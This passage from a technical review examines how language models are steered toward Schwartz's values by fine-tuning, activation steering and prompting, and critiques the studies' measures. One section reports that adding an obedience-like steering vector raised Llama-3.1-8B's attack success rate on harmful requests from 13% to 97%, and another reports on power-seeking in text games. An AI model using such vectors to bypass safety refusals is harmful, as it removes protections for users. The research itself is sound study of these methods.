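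On statements that the models had not seen in training, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 points for Falcon3, 2.4 for LLaMA and 2.6 for Qwen3. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points. When hedonism was the target, its ratings didn't fall at all in Falcon3 and fell by only 0.3 points in Qwen3 and 0.6 in LLaMA. Pleasure is the only narrow value under hedonism, so the models had very few hedonism statements to learn from.

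The stability of the other values doesn't count against Schwartz's circle, because Nie and colleagues trained the models to keep every other rating fixed.

### Verdicts on real quarrels

For a test outside the survey, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. Someone who puts personal security first would probably say the writer did nothing wrong, while someone who cares little about it might say the writer should have helped.

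GPT-4o chose the central value in each post and predicted both verdicts. It set aside posts where no single value dominated, which probably excluded many of the hardest conflicts. Two people reviewed 290 of its labels and on average rated the choice of value 4.1 out of 5 and the predicted verdicts 4.4. They saw GPT-4o's answers before judging them, so they may have been lenient.

The steered model has three possible verdicts: in the wrong, not in the wrong, or neutral. Nie and colleagues measure how the probabilities change, using what they call probability gain:

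$$PG = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

Here "low" is the verdict expected from someone who gives the value low priority, "high" is the opposite verdict, and "other" is the remaining one. For example, if training against security lowers the probability of "not in the wrong" for the loan post from 60% to 45%, and raises "in the wrong" from 30% to 42% and "neutral" from 10% to 13%, the gain is 12 + 15 + 1.5 = 28.5 points.

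Only 15 points of probability have moved in this example, because the measure counts most of the shift twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The published gains should therefore be roughly halved to see how much the verdicts changed. This table shows the values with at least 95 posts:

| Value reduced | Posts | Falcon3 | LLaMA 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | +12.5 | +25.6 | +8.7 |
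| Achievement | 95 | +13.7 | +19.2 | +39.6 |
| Power | 243 | −0.9 | +7.4 | +5.4 (not significant) |
| Security | 500 | +10.6 | +12.4 | +60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 500 | +3.5 | +9.0 | +14.0 |
| Universalism | 500 | +3.6 | +8.2 | +14.6 |
| Average over all ten values, weighted by posts | 2,902 | +5.0 | +10.5 | +18.3 |

For five values, verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models, which is evidence that training on ratings affects more than survey answers. The size of the effect is much less consistent. Qwen3 has the highest average mainly because of its very large gain for security. Without security, its average would be about 9.5, slightly below LLaMA's 10.2.

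A shift of a few points changes the final verdict only when the model was already nearly undecided. Falcon3's average gain of 5.0 moves perhaps two or three points of probability from one verdict to another, which most users would never notice.

Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and activation steering with the same survey statements. Each statement came with a generated opposite, and DPO trained the model to prefer the opposite for the target value. Average gains for DPO ranged from −3.5 to +1.2, and those for two versions of activation steering from −0.8 to +1.2. Ratings worked best in this setup. But the statements came from a survey designed for ratings, and the results of activation steering often depend on choices such as layer and strength, so different data or settings could narrow the gap.

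Raising a value was much harder than lowering it. When Nie and colleagues set the target ratings to 6, the average shift in the intended direction was 0.6 points for Falcon3, 3.6 for LLaMA and 2.1 for Qwen3. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room for an increase. This matters in practice because people who steer a model usually want to strengthen a value. They could also lower the competing values, which would fit Schwartz's view that priorities are relative.

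### The wording of the survey

Conformity stood out because its ratings on unseen statements fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points, yet verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in every model. The models had learned to rate conformity low in a survey without giving it less weight when judging a quarrel.

Nie and colleagues suspected the wording. Many of their conformity statements are about restraint, such as following an organisation's protocols, while statements about other values more often describe something a person sets out to do. They counted words such as "follow", "rules" and "respect", and found at least one in 74.5% of the conformity statements. In each of the three higher-order groups other than conservation, the figure was under 19%. (The count is a little circular, since it is hard to describe conformity without mentioning rules.)

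Nie and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than the word count. They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements to describe actions while keeping the value the same, then trained the models again. The probability gain rose from −3.6 to +3.6 in Falcon3, from −2.4 to +2.8 in LLaMA and from −3.0 to +2.0 in Qwen3.

Then they did the reverse for self-direction, benevolence and universalism. For example, they changed a statement that setting one's own educational goals motivates one to excel into a statement that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated. This reduced the gain for all three values in all three models. For universalism in Qwen3, the gain fell from +14.6 to −11.8, which means the verdicts moved in the opposite direction from the one intended.

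This result suggests that training data should describe what people with a value do as well as what they approve of. It also suggests that the models learned something closer to the particular way the statements presented universalism than to the value itself. The rewritten statements expressed the same value and had the same target rating of 1, so rephrasing shouldn't have reversed the effect if training had changed the models' priority for universalism in general.

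### Choices in text games

Nie and colleagues also tested some of the models on MACHIAVELLI, 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses actions from a list. Labels mark the choices that involve seeking power, harming other characters or breaking moral rules. The researchers prompted the models to complete certain achievements and earn as many points as possible.

Models with a lower rating for achievement had lower normalized game scores than the control models, by 7.3 for Qwen3, 3.1 for LLaMA and 9.6 for Falcon3. They also committed fewer moral violations, though the drop for LLaMA was small (0.5). The lower scores could mean that models which value achievement less do less to win, or that the models had become worse at the games. A loss of general ability probably explains only part of the drop, since average scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by at most 2.3 percentage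 points after value training.

Fine-tuning models to value power less had no consistent effect on measured power-seeking, which stayed the same in Qwen3, fell by 1.7 in Falcon3 and rose by 5.5 in LLaMA. Nie and colleagues point out that their survey statements describe legitimate influence, wealth and reputation, whereas the games also measure power-seeking that harms other people. A model could therefore stop endorsing ambition at work but still threaten a character in a story.

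In an earlier version of their paper, Nie and colleagues changed several values at once. One profile reduced both kinds of power to 1 and raised concern for others to 5, while another raised caring and concern to 6. They reported that such combinations could reduce immoral and power-seeking behaviour overall. Changing several values may work better because most choices in the games involve more than one, but it also makes it harder to tell which change had the effect.

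### Values and the features that accompany them

The wording experiment raises the general problem that a model may learn a feature that accompanies a value, such as a formal style or a cautious tone, instead of the value itself. Ordinary test questions won't reveal this if the same feature appears in them.

The Deep Value Benchmark, published in 2025, separates a user's values from their preferences about style. It gives a model a series of choices by one user, who might always prefer formal answers that avoid harm to informal answers that promote justice. It then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the same user would prefer a formal answer that promotes justice or an informal answer that avoids harm.

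Nine models followed the underlying value in only 30% of such choices on average, when guessing would give 50%, so they clearly tended to follow the surface feature. The user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so this isn't exactly a reasoning error. But most people who state a preference between avoiding harm and promoting justice would be surprised that the model took it as a preference for formal language.

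The benchmark's values are moral principles such as justice and avoiding harm, which don't come from Schwartz's list, and the models learned them from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well fine-tuning on Schwartz's values works. Fine-tuning usually involves many more examples, and if these vary enough in style and topic, the value may be the only thing they have in common.

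The datasets used for fine-tuning often lack that variety. In FULCRA, answers that support security tend to be refusals or warnings, so a model rewarded for security could learn to refuse. A trainer could check for this with the benchmark's method, by asking the model to choose between a helpful answer that supports security and a refusal that doesn't.

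## Steering through a model's activations

Activation steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a developer can strengthen a value in one conversation and stop doing so in the next. It also needs little data. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) made a steering vector for each of Schwartz's ten values from only 100 pairs of short texts. But as with fine-tuning, the examples can introduce other features that accompany the value. If the texts that express security also mention computers more often, the vector will partly represent computers.

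### Making a vector and adding it

Each layer of a language model adds changes to the activations. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and in Qwen2.5-7B it has 3,584 numbers per token. In activation steering, researchers add one more change, which they compute beforehand.

The basic recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses the mean difference between the two sides of the contrastive pairs:

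$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(q_i, y_i^{+}) - a(q_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $a(q, y)$ is the activation at a chosen layer when the model processes question $q$ with answer $y$. The answer $y^{+}$ expresses the value and $y^{-}$ does not. While the model generates text, the system replaces each activation $a$ at that layer with

$$a + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength coefficient.

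Suppose a layer's activations had only three numbers. If they average (2, 1, 5) for answers that express tradition and (1, 1, 3) for the others, the vector is the difference, (1, 0, 2). Adding it with a strength of 2 turns an activation of (0, 4, 1) into (2, 4, 5). Random differences between the answers mostly cancel out in the average, but any consistent difference stays in the vector, even if it is unrelated to tradition.

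A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative strength pushes it away from the value. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-9B, the model chose the value-expressing answer most often at strengths between 15 and 20, and less often beyond that. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a strength of 4 for Qwen2.5-7B, the highest that lowered the model's score by less than five points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The strengths in the two papers aren't comparable, because Abootorabi and colleagues first rescale every CAA vector to a length of 1.

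The choice of layer also matters. Abootorabi and colleagues picked the layer where the activations for the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart. Han and colleagues tried the layers in turn and kept the one that raised questionnaire scores most. Both groups chose layers near the middle of the model.

Han and colleagues also tested which tokens to average over when making the vector. Averaging over the whole answer raised the target value's PVQ score by 2.4 points. Using only the first five tokens raised it by 2.1, and using five from the middle raised it by 0.1. The information about a value therefore seems to be spread through the answer.

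### ConVA and the problem of context

In developing their method, Controlled Value Vector Activation (ConVA), Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for sentences that promote a value and sentences that resist it. For security, the sentences promoting it often used words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", while those resisting it often used "social" and "policies". The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A vector made from these sentences would partly represent computer security.

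They then had GPT-4o write the positive texts first, followed by a counterpart to each in which the character acts against the value but the scene, pronouns and sentence structure stay as similar as possible. The two sets of texts now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and the others included words about security itself, such as "safe" and "unpredictability". Three people checked 200 texts and judged between 95% and 99% of them to fit the intended value or its opposite.

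These negative texts reject the value instead of leaving it out, so a ConVA vector for security runs from opposing security to supporting it.

ConVA gets the vector from a classifier instead of the mean difference. The classifier learns to separate the activations of positive and negative texts, and its estimate that an activation $a$ expresses the value is

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

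where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ a learned constant. The steering vector is $w$ rescaled to a length of 1, since moving an activation in that direction raises $P$ fastest.

The strength changes from token to token. Jin and colleagues set a target probability $P_0$ and make the smallest change that reaches it:

$$\alpha = \frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w \cdot a + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

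For tradition in Llama-2-7B, $P_0$ is 0.92. Suppose $w$ has a length of 2. If the classifier gives an activation a probability of 0.30, the formula gives a strength of about 1.6. At a probability of 0.80, the strength is about 0.5, and above 0.92 ConVA makes no change. It steers every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five layers, where changes tended to spoil the wording.

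ConVA's gate applies steering only when a value detector scores the user's question at or above a threshold. Another team built the detector for the 2023 competition. The thresholds range from 0.6 for achievement to 0.007 for hedonism. Detectors seldom give rare values a high probability, so with a single threshold ConVA would probably not have steered towards hedonism.

The gate makes a large difference to general ability. On four MMLU subjects that Jin and colleagues considered unrelated to the ten values, Llama-2-7B scored 47.6% without steering, 27.2% with ConVA but no gate, and 45.5% with the gate. Guessing would give about 25%. The gate helps by blocking the intervention on unrelated questions, so these scores don't show how much knowledge the model loses when a question does concern the value and the full intervention applies.

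### How well ConVA works

Jin and colleagues tested each value on 100 dilemmas written by GPT-4o, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer prioritised the value. One dilemma was whether to celebrate traditional holidays even if that meant neglecting more modern celebrations. Llama-2's unsteered answer listed pros and cons. Its answer with ConVA described the holidays as a source of joy that people should cherish. Its answer with ordinary CAA also favoured the holidays, but misspelt the word as "holays".

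Across the ten values, ConVA's success rate on Llama-2-7B was on average 29.6% higher than that of the competing methods, and at least 97% of its answers were grammatical for every value. On other models, the average improvement ranged from 13.8% to 98.5%. Some values, including power, were harder to strengthen than others.

Three people also judged 100 answers from each method. The table gives the average of their ratings:

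| Method | Answer prioritises the value | Answer is fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing someone who holds the value | 38% | 100% |
| CAA | 49% | 86% |
| ConVA | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's verdicts on success matched the majority of the three people in 94% of cases, so the judging seems sound. The questions are more of a problem, because "yes" is the answer that favours achievement in all ten of the achievement dilemmas that Jin and colleagues print. One is whether to take on a demanding project despite the long hours. A vector that made the model more inclined to say yes to anything would do well on such questions. Rewording half of them so that "no" favoured achievement would have separated a general tendency to say yes from a preference for achievement.

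ConVA also beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, but Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on FULCRA, where most answers respond to dangerous questions. Such data provides little training for dilemmas about holidays and careers.

The classifier may not be why ConVA does better than CAA. Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector at the same strength, and the mean difference worked better, raising PVQ scores in Qwen2.5-7B by 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 for a classifier's weights. ConVA's advantage may therefore come mostly from its cleaner pairs, from steering at many layers, or from adjusting the strength for each token. Jin and colleagues tested the pairs separately and found that ConVA did worse on every value without the controlled contexts.

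ConVA strengthens one value at a time, whereas *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses several. Its system has vectors for 31 values, including Schwartz's ten. It picks the six most relevant to a question, generates a separate steered comment for each, and has another model combine the comments. On health questions, this raised the share of relevant values that Llama-2-7B's answers covered from 21% to 36%, while prompting the model to play different people reached 23%. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the prompting method covered more than steering did, at 44% compared with 37%.

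### Values with and without an instruction

A model can express a value because it is instructed to or because its training has made it likely to. Han and colleagues call the first case prompted and the second intrinsic, and made a steering vector for each.

The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots and that touched on Schwartz's values. Models answered each message twice, once without a system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model) and once with a prompt containing a statement such as "You value Stimulation" and a definition of the value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the target value, and each steering vector is the mean difference in activations between the two groups.

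Unlike ConVA's pairs, these groups contain answers to different questions. In the example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value gives advice on raising a salary, while the answer that doesn't express it gives advice on how to stop judging oneself by one's productivity. The vector for achievement could therefore partly represent careers as a topic.

For every value, the intrinsic and prompted vectors point in broadly similar directions. To see what is particular to each, Han and colleagues removed the part of one vector that lies along the other:

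$$v_{\text{int}}' = v_{\text{int}} - \frac{v_{\text{int}} \cdot v_{\text{pr}}}{v_{\text{pr}} \cdot v_{\text{pr}}}\, v_{\text{pr}}$$

The prompted remainder is the same with the labels swapped. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four vectors, which they had made entirely from English text, and gave it the PVQ in five languages. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score on the six-point scale:

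| Vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Intrinsic remainder | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 |

The full vectors work in all four other languages, and they work better in Spanish and French than in English. If they mainly promoted certain English words, they should have lost most of their effect in those languages.

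However, the scores are raw, so a vector that made the model rate every portrait higher would also raise them. Free-form answers to the same items are better evidence. GPT-4o scored these from 0 to 10, and both full vectors raised the target value's score by 0.8 to 1.3 points in every language. In this format the prompted vector was barely stronger than the intrinsic one.

Transfer to other languages also depends on the model and the strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full vectors raised PVQ scores in all five languages at a strength of 2. At a strength of 4, the intrinsic vector still raised English scores by 1.5 points but lowered Chinese scores by 0.3 and Korean scores by 0.6. The prompted vector lowered Chinese scores by 1.7. A developer who tunes the strength only in English could reverse the effect for users who write in Chinese.

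The intrinsic vector produces slightly more varied wording. In answers steered towards achievement, common words included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. The difference is clearer in the remainders: 40% of two-word sequences were distinct with the intrinsic remainder, compared with 20% with the prompted one.

What remains of a prompted vector after subtracting the intrinsic one seems to represent obedience as much as any value. Han and colleagues computed this difference for each of the ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions. Adding their average to a model made it follow instructions more closely in tasks unrelated to Schwartz's values, such as translating a sentence with a specified gender. It also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. On one set of these requests, the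 attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13% to 97%.

This may follow from how they made the vector. If every answer in the prompted condition responds to an instruction to express the value, sorting the answers by whether they express it also sorts them by whether the model obeyed. Anyone who wants a vector for the value rather than for compliance therefore has reason to make it from answers given without that instruction.

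### Do the vectors form a circle?

If a model represents values much as Schwartz describes them, the vectors for compatible values should point in similar directions and those for conflicting values in opposite directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

Jin and colleagues found that values from the same higher-order group had similar vectors in Llama-2-7B, but so did some opposing values, including security and self-direction. They concluded that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with people's. But all their positive texts express approval of something and all their negative texts express resistance to it, so a simpler explanation may be that the ten vectors share a component for approval, which makes even opposing values look alike.

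Abootorabi and colleagues removed such components by subtracting the average of all their vectors before comparing them. They used the 20 value categories of the argument corpora. On a circle of 20 equally spaced values, each step is 360° / 20 = 18°, so the predicted similarity between two values $k$ steps apart is

$$\cos(k \times 18^\circ)$$

For neighbours such as caring and concern for others, $k$ is 1 and the prediction is cos 18° = 0.95. Stimulation and face are five steps apart, so the prediction is cos 90° = 0. Tradition and self-direction in thought are ten steps apart, so the prediction is cos 180° = −1.

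This simplifies Schwartz's theory, which doesn't promise equal gaps and doesn't include one of the 20 categories, universalism: objectivity.

The 20 values form 190 pairs. Abootorabi and colleagues ranked the pairs by actual similarity and by predicted similarity, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for seven steering methods, representing each by the average change it makes to the activations. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, before and after instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

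| Method | How it steers | Qwen, base | Qwen, instruction-tuned | Llama, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Adds the mean difference after splitting activations into many separate features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| CAA | Adds the mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SphericalSteer | Rotates the activation towards the mean difference without changing its length | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | Moves the activation in small steps towards the region where value-expressing answers lie | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
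| BiPO | Learns a vector from preferred and rejected answers, much as DPO trains weights | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT | Learns a vector that makes the value-expressing answer more probable | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| COLD-Steer | Imitates the effect of a small training step on the activations | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| (No steering) | Average activation for each value's answers | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

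SAS, CAA, SphericalSteer and ODESteer start from where the two kinds of answer lie among the model's activations, and all four correlate significantly with Schwartz's circle. BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer, which start from the model's outputs, show no significant correlation.

Even the best result, for SAS, is moderate. The ordinary correlation between actual and predicted similarities is also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$).

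Abootorabi and colleagues overstate the strength of the SAS result when they put the odds of it arising by chance below one in ten trillion. Their test treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, but the pairs come from only 20 vectors, so one odd vector affects 19 pairs. Shuffling the names of the values many times and recalculating the correlation each time would give a more trustworthy figure.

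Within a model family, the correlation rises with model size. For CAA it goes from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the one with 9 billion. Comparisons between families are less reliable, because Abootorabi and colleagues report two correlations for CAA on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.50 when they compare methods and 0.37 when they compare models. They don't explain this difference, which is larger than the difference between Llama and Qwen.

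Instruction tuning lowers the correlation for every method, which matters because people mostly use instruction-tuned models. But it may only weaken Schwartz's circle, not erase it. When Han and colleagues took the directions common to their intrinsic and prompted vectors in instruction-tuned models and reduced them to two dimensions, the values fell into groups much like Schwartz's. The remaining parts of the vectors showed no such pattern.

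### Could the labels have produced the circle?

The same argument can serve as the positive answer for several values, such as concern and tolerance. If neighbouring values share arguments more often than distant ones do, their vectors are computed partly from the same sentences and will be similar even if the model does not represent the values as related.

Abootorabi and colleagues partly checked this with a sample that favoured arguments with a single label. The correlation in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA, but remained significant. They attributed the drop to a different mix of arguments, because the correlation for unsteered activations also fell, but shared labels would explain both drops equally well. Some values had too few single-label arguments, so only about half of the new sample had a single label. Shared labels could therefore also explain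 some of the remaining correlation.

Other checks gave better results. A completely new sample of answers gave 0.45 for SAS and 0.44 for CAA, and paraphrasing all the text gave 0.44 and 0.46. The methods that start from activations also did better than the others on a different theory of morality, which sorts six moral concerns into two families. Their vectors were more alike within a family than across families, while the other methods' vectors showed little or no such difference.

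### Steering one value and testing the rest

To test whether the circle among the vectors affects the model's answers, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the 20 values in turn and tested the model on all the others. Each test question offers two answers, one that expresses the value and one written to be neutral about it. The results form a 20 by 20 table, with a row for each value steered towards and a column for each value tested. Excluding the diagonal, where the two values are the same, the table has 380 entries.

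Some vectors raise the scores for all values, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. Abootorabi and colleagues correct for both by subtracting the row and column averages. Suppose steering towards achievement raises other values by 5 percentage points on average, and dominance and tradition are both as easy to raise as the average value. If dominance rises by 8 points and tradition by 2, their entries become +3 and −3.

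The correction shows which values rise more than expected, but not whether any value falls. Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering suppresses opposing values, yet the corrected table would look the same if those values also rose, only by less.

They then averaged the entries by distance on the circle and scored how steadily the average falls from one step to ten, with 1 meaning a perfect decline. On Qwen, the four methods that start from activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the other three between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the first group scored between 0.43 and 0.99, while the methods that start from outputs scored below zero, which means distant values tended to gain more than near ones.

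OPT and SphericalSteer both raised the share of answers expressing the target value by between 9 and 10 percentage points on Qwen, so this measure doesn't show the difference between them. OPT can learn any direction that makes the right answer more probable, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the value.

This can happen even in a model with only two numbers per activation, $x$ and $y$. Suppose its answers to security questions depend on $x + y$, and its answers to conformity questions on $y$ alone. If texts that express security differ from others only in $y$, the mean difference is a vector such as (0, 2). An optimised vector might be (2, 0). Both work equally well for security because they raise $x + y$ by 2, but the mean difference also raises $y$, so it strengthens conformity, security's neighbour on the circle.

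The methods weren't equally effective on every model. On Llama, SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer raised the target value by 18 to 20 points, while the methods that start from outputs raised it by 6 to 8. The first three methods' better transfer on Llama could partly reflect their stronger steering. Across all 14 combinations of method and model, transfer correlated at 0.84 with fidelity to the circle and at 0.78 with success on the target, but 14 cases are too few to show which matters more.

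The test is also small. Abootorabi and colleagues used 200 pairs per value and kept a tenth for testing, about 20 questions for each. A single changed answer moves a score by 5 points, so the measured effect of one particular value on another is weak evidence. Averages over many entries are more reliable.

The model also never has to choose between two values. The neutral answers mostly object to the proposal in the question, so a model can pick the value-expressing answer because that answer supports the proposal. Choosing an appeal to security over an objection about costs is also easier than choosing security over self-direction, the kind of choice Schwartz's theory is about. ConVA's dilemmas are closer to that kind of choice, despite their one-sided wording.

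### Causal graphs of a model's values

Abootorabi and colleagues name *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), by Yipeng Kang and colleagues, as the work closest to their own. That paper represents the relations between values as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first changes the second. Yipeng Kang and colleagues inferred such graphs from questionnaires that models answered while playing different roles, and from the effects of altering features inside the models.

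Abootorabi and colleagues report that the graphs for language models differed from the graph for people. Even so, planning the steering with a model's own graph reduced side effects.

This is compatible with the circle results. A correlation of 0.5 allows for relations that Schwartz's theory doesn't predict, and the two studies measure different things. Similarity between vectors is the same in both directions, but an arrow can hold in only one. For example, strengthening tradition might raise conformity in a model while strengthening conformity leaves tradition unchanged. The 380 entries of the transfer table record both directions separately and could be used to look for such cases. Abootorabi and colleagues compared the entries with distance on the circle and with Schwartz's groups of values, which are both the same in either direction.

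## Prompting with a value profile, alone and combined with other methods

Prompting works on any model that accepts text, while fine-tuning and activation steering require access to a model's inner workings, which companies often don't give. Prompting also suits personalisation, since a system can write a different prompt for each user and question.

### One value in the prompt

Researchers have looked for Schwartz's circle in models' answers as well as in steering vectors. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models the 57-item PVQ, with all the items in one session. A person who rates dominance highly seldom rates caring just as highly, and they tested whether a model's answers follow such patterns when it plays one person.

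They compared five prompts. One contained only the questionnaire's standard instructions. Three others included an instruction to answer as someone with a certain name, as someone of a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character the model had just invented. The fifth, which they call the Value Anchor prompt, included an instruction to answer as a person with one particular value, such as protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution. They took the wording of the value from a different questionnaire, so the model couldn't simply match it to the same phrase in the PVQ.

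Each model answered 300 times per prompt at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words). Rozen and colleagues then drew a map of the nineteen values for each prompt, placing two values close together if their scores tended to rise together. They laid each map over one made from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and added up the squared distances between each value's two positions, so a perfect match would give 0.

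| Who the model answers as | Distance from the human map, across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 0.42–0.92 |
| Someone with a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Someone with a certain title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| A character the model invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Someone with one stated value | 0.10–0.23 |

Stating a value gave the closest match in ten of the twelve combinations of model and temperature. In the other two, invented characters did equally well with GPT-4, and demographic details did slightly better with Gemma 2 27B.

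The value named in the prompt received the highest score, and the other values scored lower the farther they were from it on Schwartz's circle. In five of the six models, the average scores formed a smooth wave. The prompt mentions only one value, so the model must have learned beforehand how the others relate to it, either from the way people write or from descriptions of Schwartz's theory.

These correlations depend heavily on the study's design, though. The researchers chose nineteen stated values spread around the whole circle, and at the lowest temperature a model gives nearly the same answers to the same prompt. The 300 runs therefore contain far fewer than 300 different "people". With the standard instructions, the answers hardly varied, so there was little except noise to correlate.

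Naming one value in a prompt also shifts the model's neighbouring values, though Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested this only with a questionnaire.

### Values gained, retained and lost

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, developed a way to score value prompts on ordinary dialogue. They had a model with 13 billion parameters write the next turn in 1,000 everyday conversations, and ran a value detector before and after. For a given value there are four possible outcomes. The reply can add the value to a conversation that lacked it (a gain, $G$), keep it ($R$, retained), drop it ($L$, lost) or leave it absent ($N$, neutral). The score is

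$$S = G + R - L - 0.5N$$

which they rescale so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best.

The detector found self-direction in 310 of the conversations at the start. When the researchers asked only for a short response, the model gained the value 175 times, retained it 192 times, lost it 118 times and left it absent 515 times. This gives 175 + 192 − 118 − 257.5 = −8.5, or 0.39 after rescaling. They then asked for a short response "that aligns with the value" of self-direction, and the score rose to 0.85. Here are four of the ten values, with the result for the plain request before the arrow and the result for the value request after it:

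| Value | Gained | Retained | Lost | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 175 → 550 | 192 → 292 | 118 → 18 | 0.39 → 0.85 |
| Achievement | 211 → 522 | 324 → 403 | 87 → 8 | 0.57 → 0.93 |
| Universalism | 236 → 337 | 553 → 588 | 45 → 10 | 0.81 → 0.93 |
| Conformity | 232 → 313 | 180 → 201 | 69 → 48 | 0.44 → 0.54 |

The average over all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83, and every value improved. Abbo and Belpaeme list universalism among the values that benefited more than others, but in their figures it had the second-smallest rise, because the model already expressed it often. Conformity improved least, and they suggest that it may be too abstract or too dependent on social context to express in a short turn.

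The detector is a weak point, with an F1 of 0.66 on labelled scenarios from ValueNet. Before any steering, it found an average of about four of the ten values in the last two turns of a conversation. That is a lot for small talk, so many of these detections are probably false alarms. The value request also names the value, so a model might trigger the detector just by repeating the word.

The scoring rule deducts half a point whenever a value stays absent, so it rewards a model for bringing up values where they don't belong. A fixed target in BaseAlign has the same problem.

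### Asking for more or less of a value

A user's profile contains low priorities as well as high ones, so Kim and colleagues tested whether models can express a value at a chosen strength. They told each model that it was a person who "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" or "strongly rejects" a particular value, and then defined that value. They tested ten models on 32 values, including twelve based on Schwartz, using 500 questions from five existing datasets. They scored the answers from −10 to +10 by ranking them among texts from the VALUEFLOW database, then compared them with each model's unsteered answers.

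Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, especially when the prompt called for rejecting a value. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved most in both directions, while GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Mistral Small 3.1 were in between. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so this ranking is weak evidence about current models.

One question offers a choice between giving a large sum to charity and keeping it for a long-awaited luxury. Kim and colleagues told the models to answer as someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them. Gemini kept the luxury. Claude refused to play the part, and Phi-4 proposed splitting the money. Qwen3 gave the money away, with a muddled explanation about acting against other people's interests. (The charity would help strangers, so in Schwartz's terms the question is more about universalism than benevolence. The models that kept the money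 had extended the rejection to a neighbouring value.)

Values differed as much as models did. Many of Schwartz's values moved in both directions, but some did not:

- Conformity hardly moved either way.
- Hedonism rose on request but resisted attempts to lower it.
- Security mostly fell, because the models already supported it so strongly that it had little room to rise.

Conformity may be hard to shift partly because the label is so broad. In a separate test, a direct request to reject conformity left the average score at +4.7, which is still clearly supportive. When the researchers asked models to reject its two narrower parts, conformity to rules and interpersonal conformity, the score fell to −1.7. Splitting benevolence made little difference (−3.7, compared with −3.3 for the direct request). The conformity score may have fallen only because two rejections are a stronger instruction than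 one, but a developer who struggles to shift a broad value could try targeting its parts.

Kim and colleagues also told the models to infer the user's values from three short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with. This is closer to how a chatbot might learn about someone from earlier conversations. The models kept roughly the same order, but the largest shifts became smaller, which suggests that examples steer models less strongly than a direct description does.

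Gemma 3 27B judged all the answers, including its own, and seemed to be among the easiest models to steer. Using a different judge changed the scores for unsteered answers only modestly. The published check doesn't cover steered answers, where any bias the judge has towards its own way of expressing a value would matter more.

The models' answers shifted about as much on questions barely related to the target value as on closely related ones. A model told to value tradition, for example, will apparently give a more traditional answer to almost any question. A system that prompts with values therefore has to decide which values should influence each answer.

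### Several values at once

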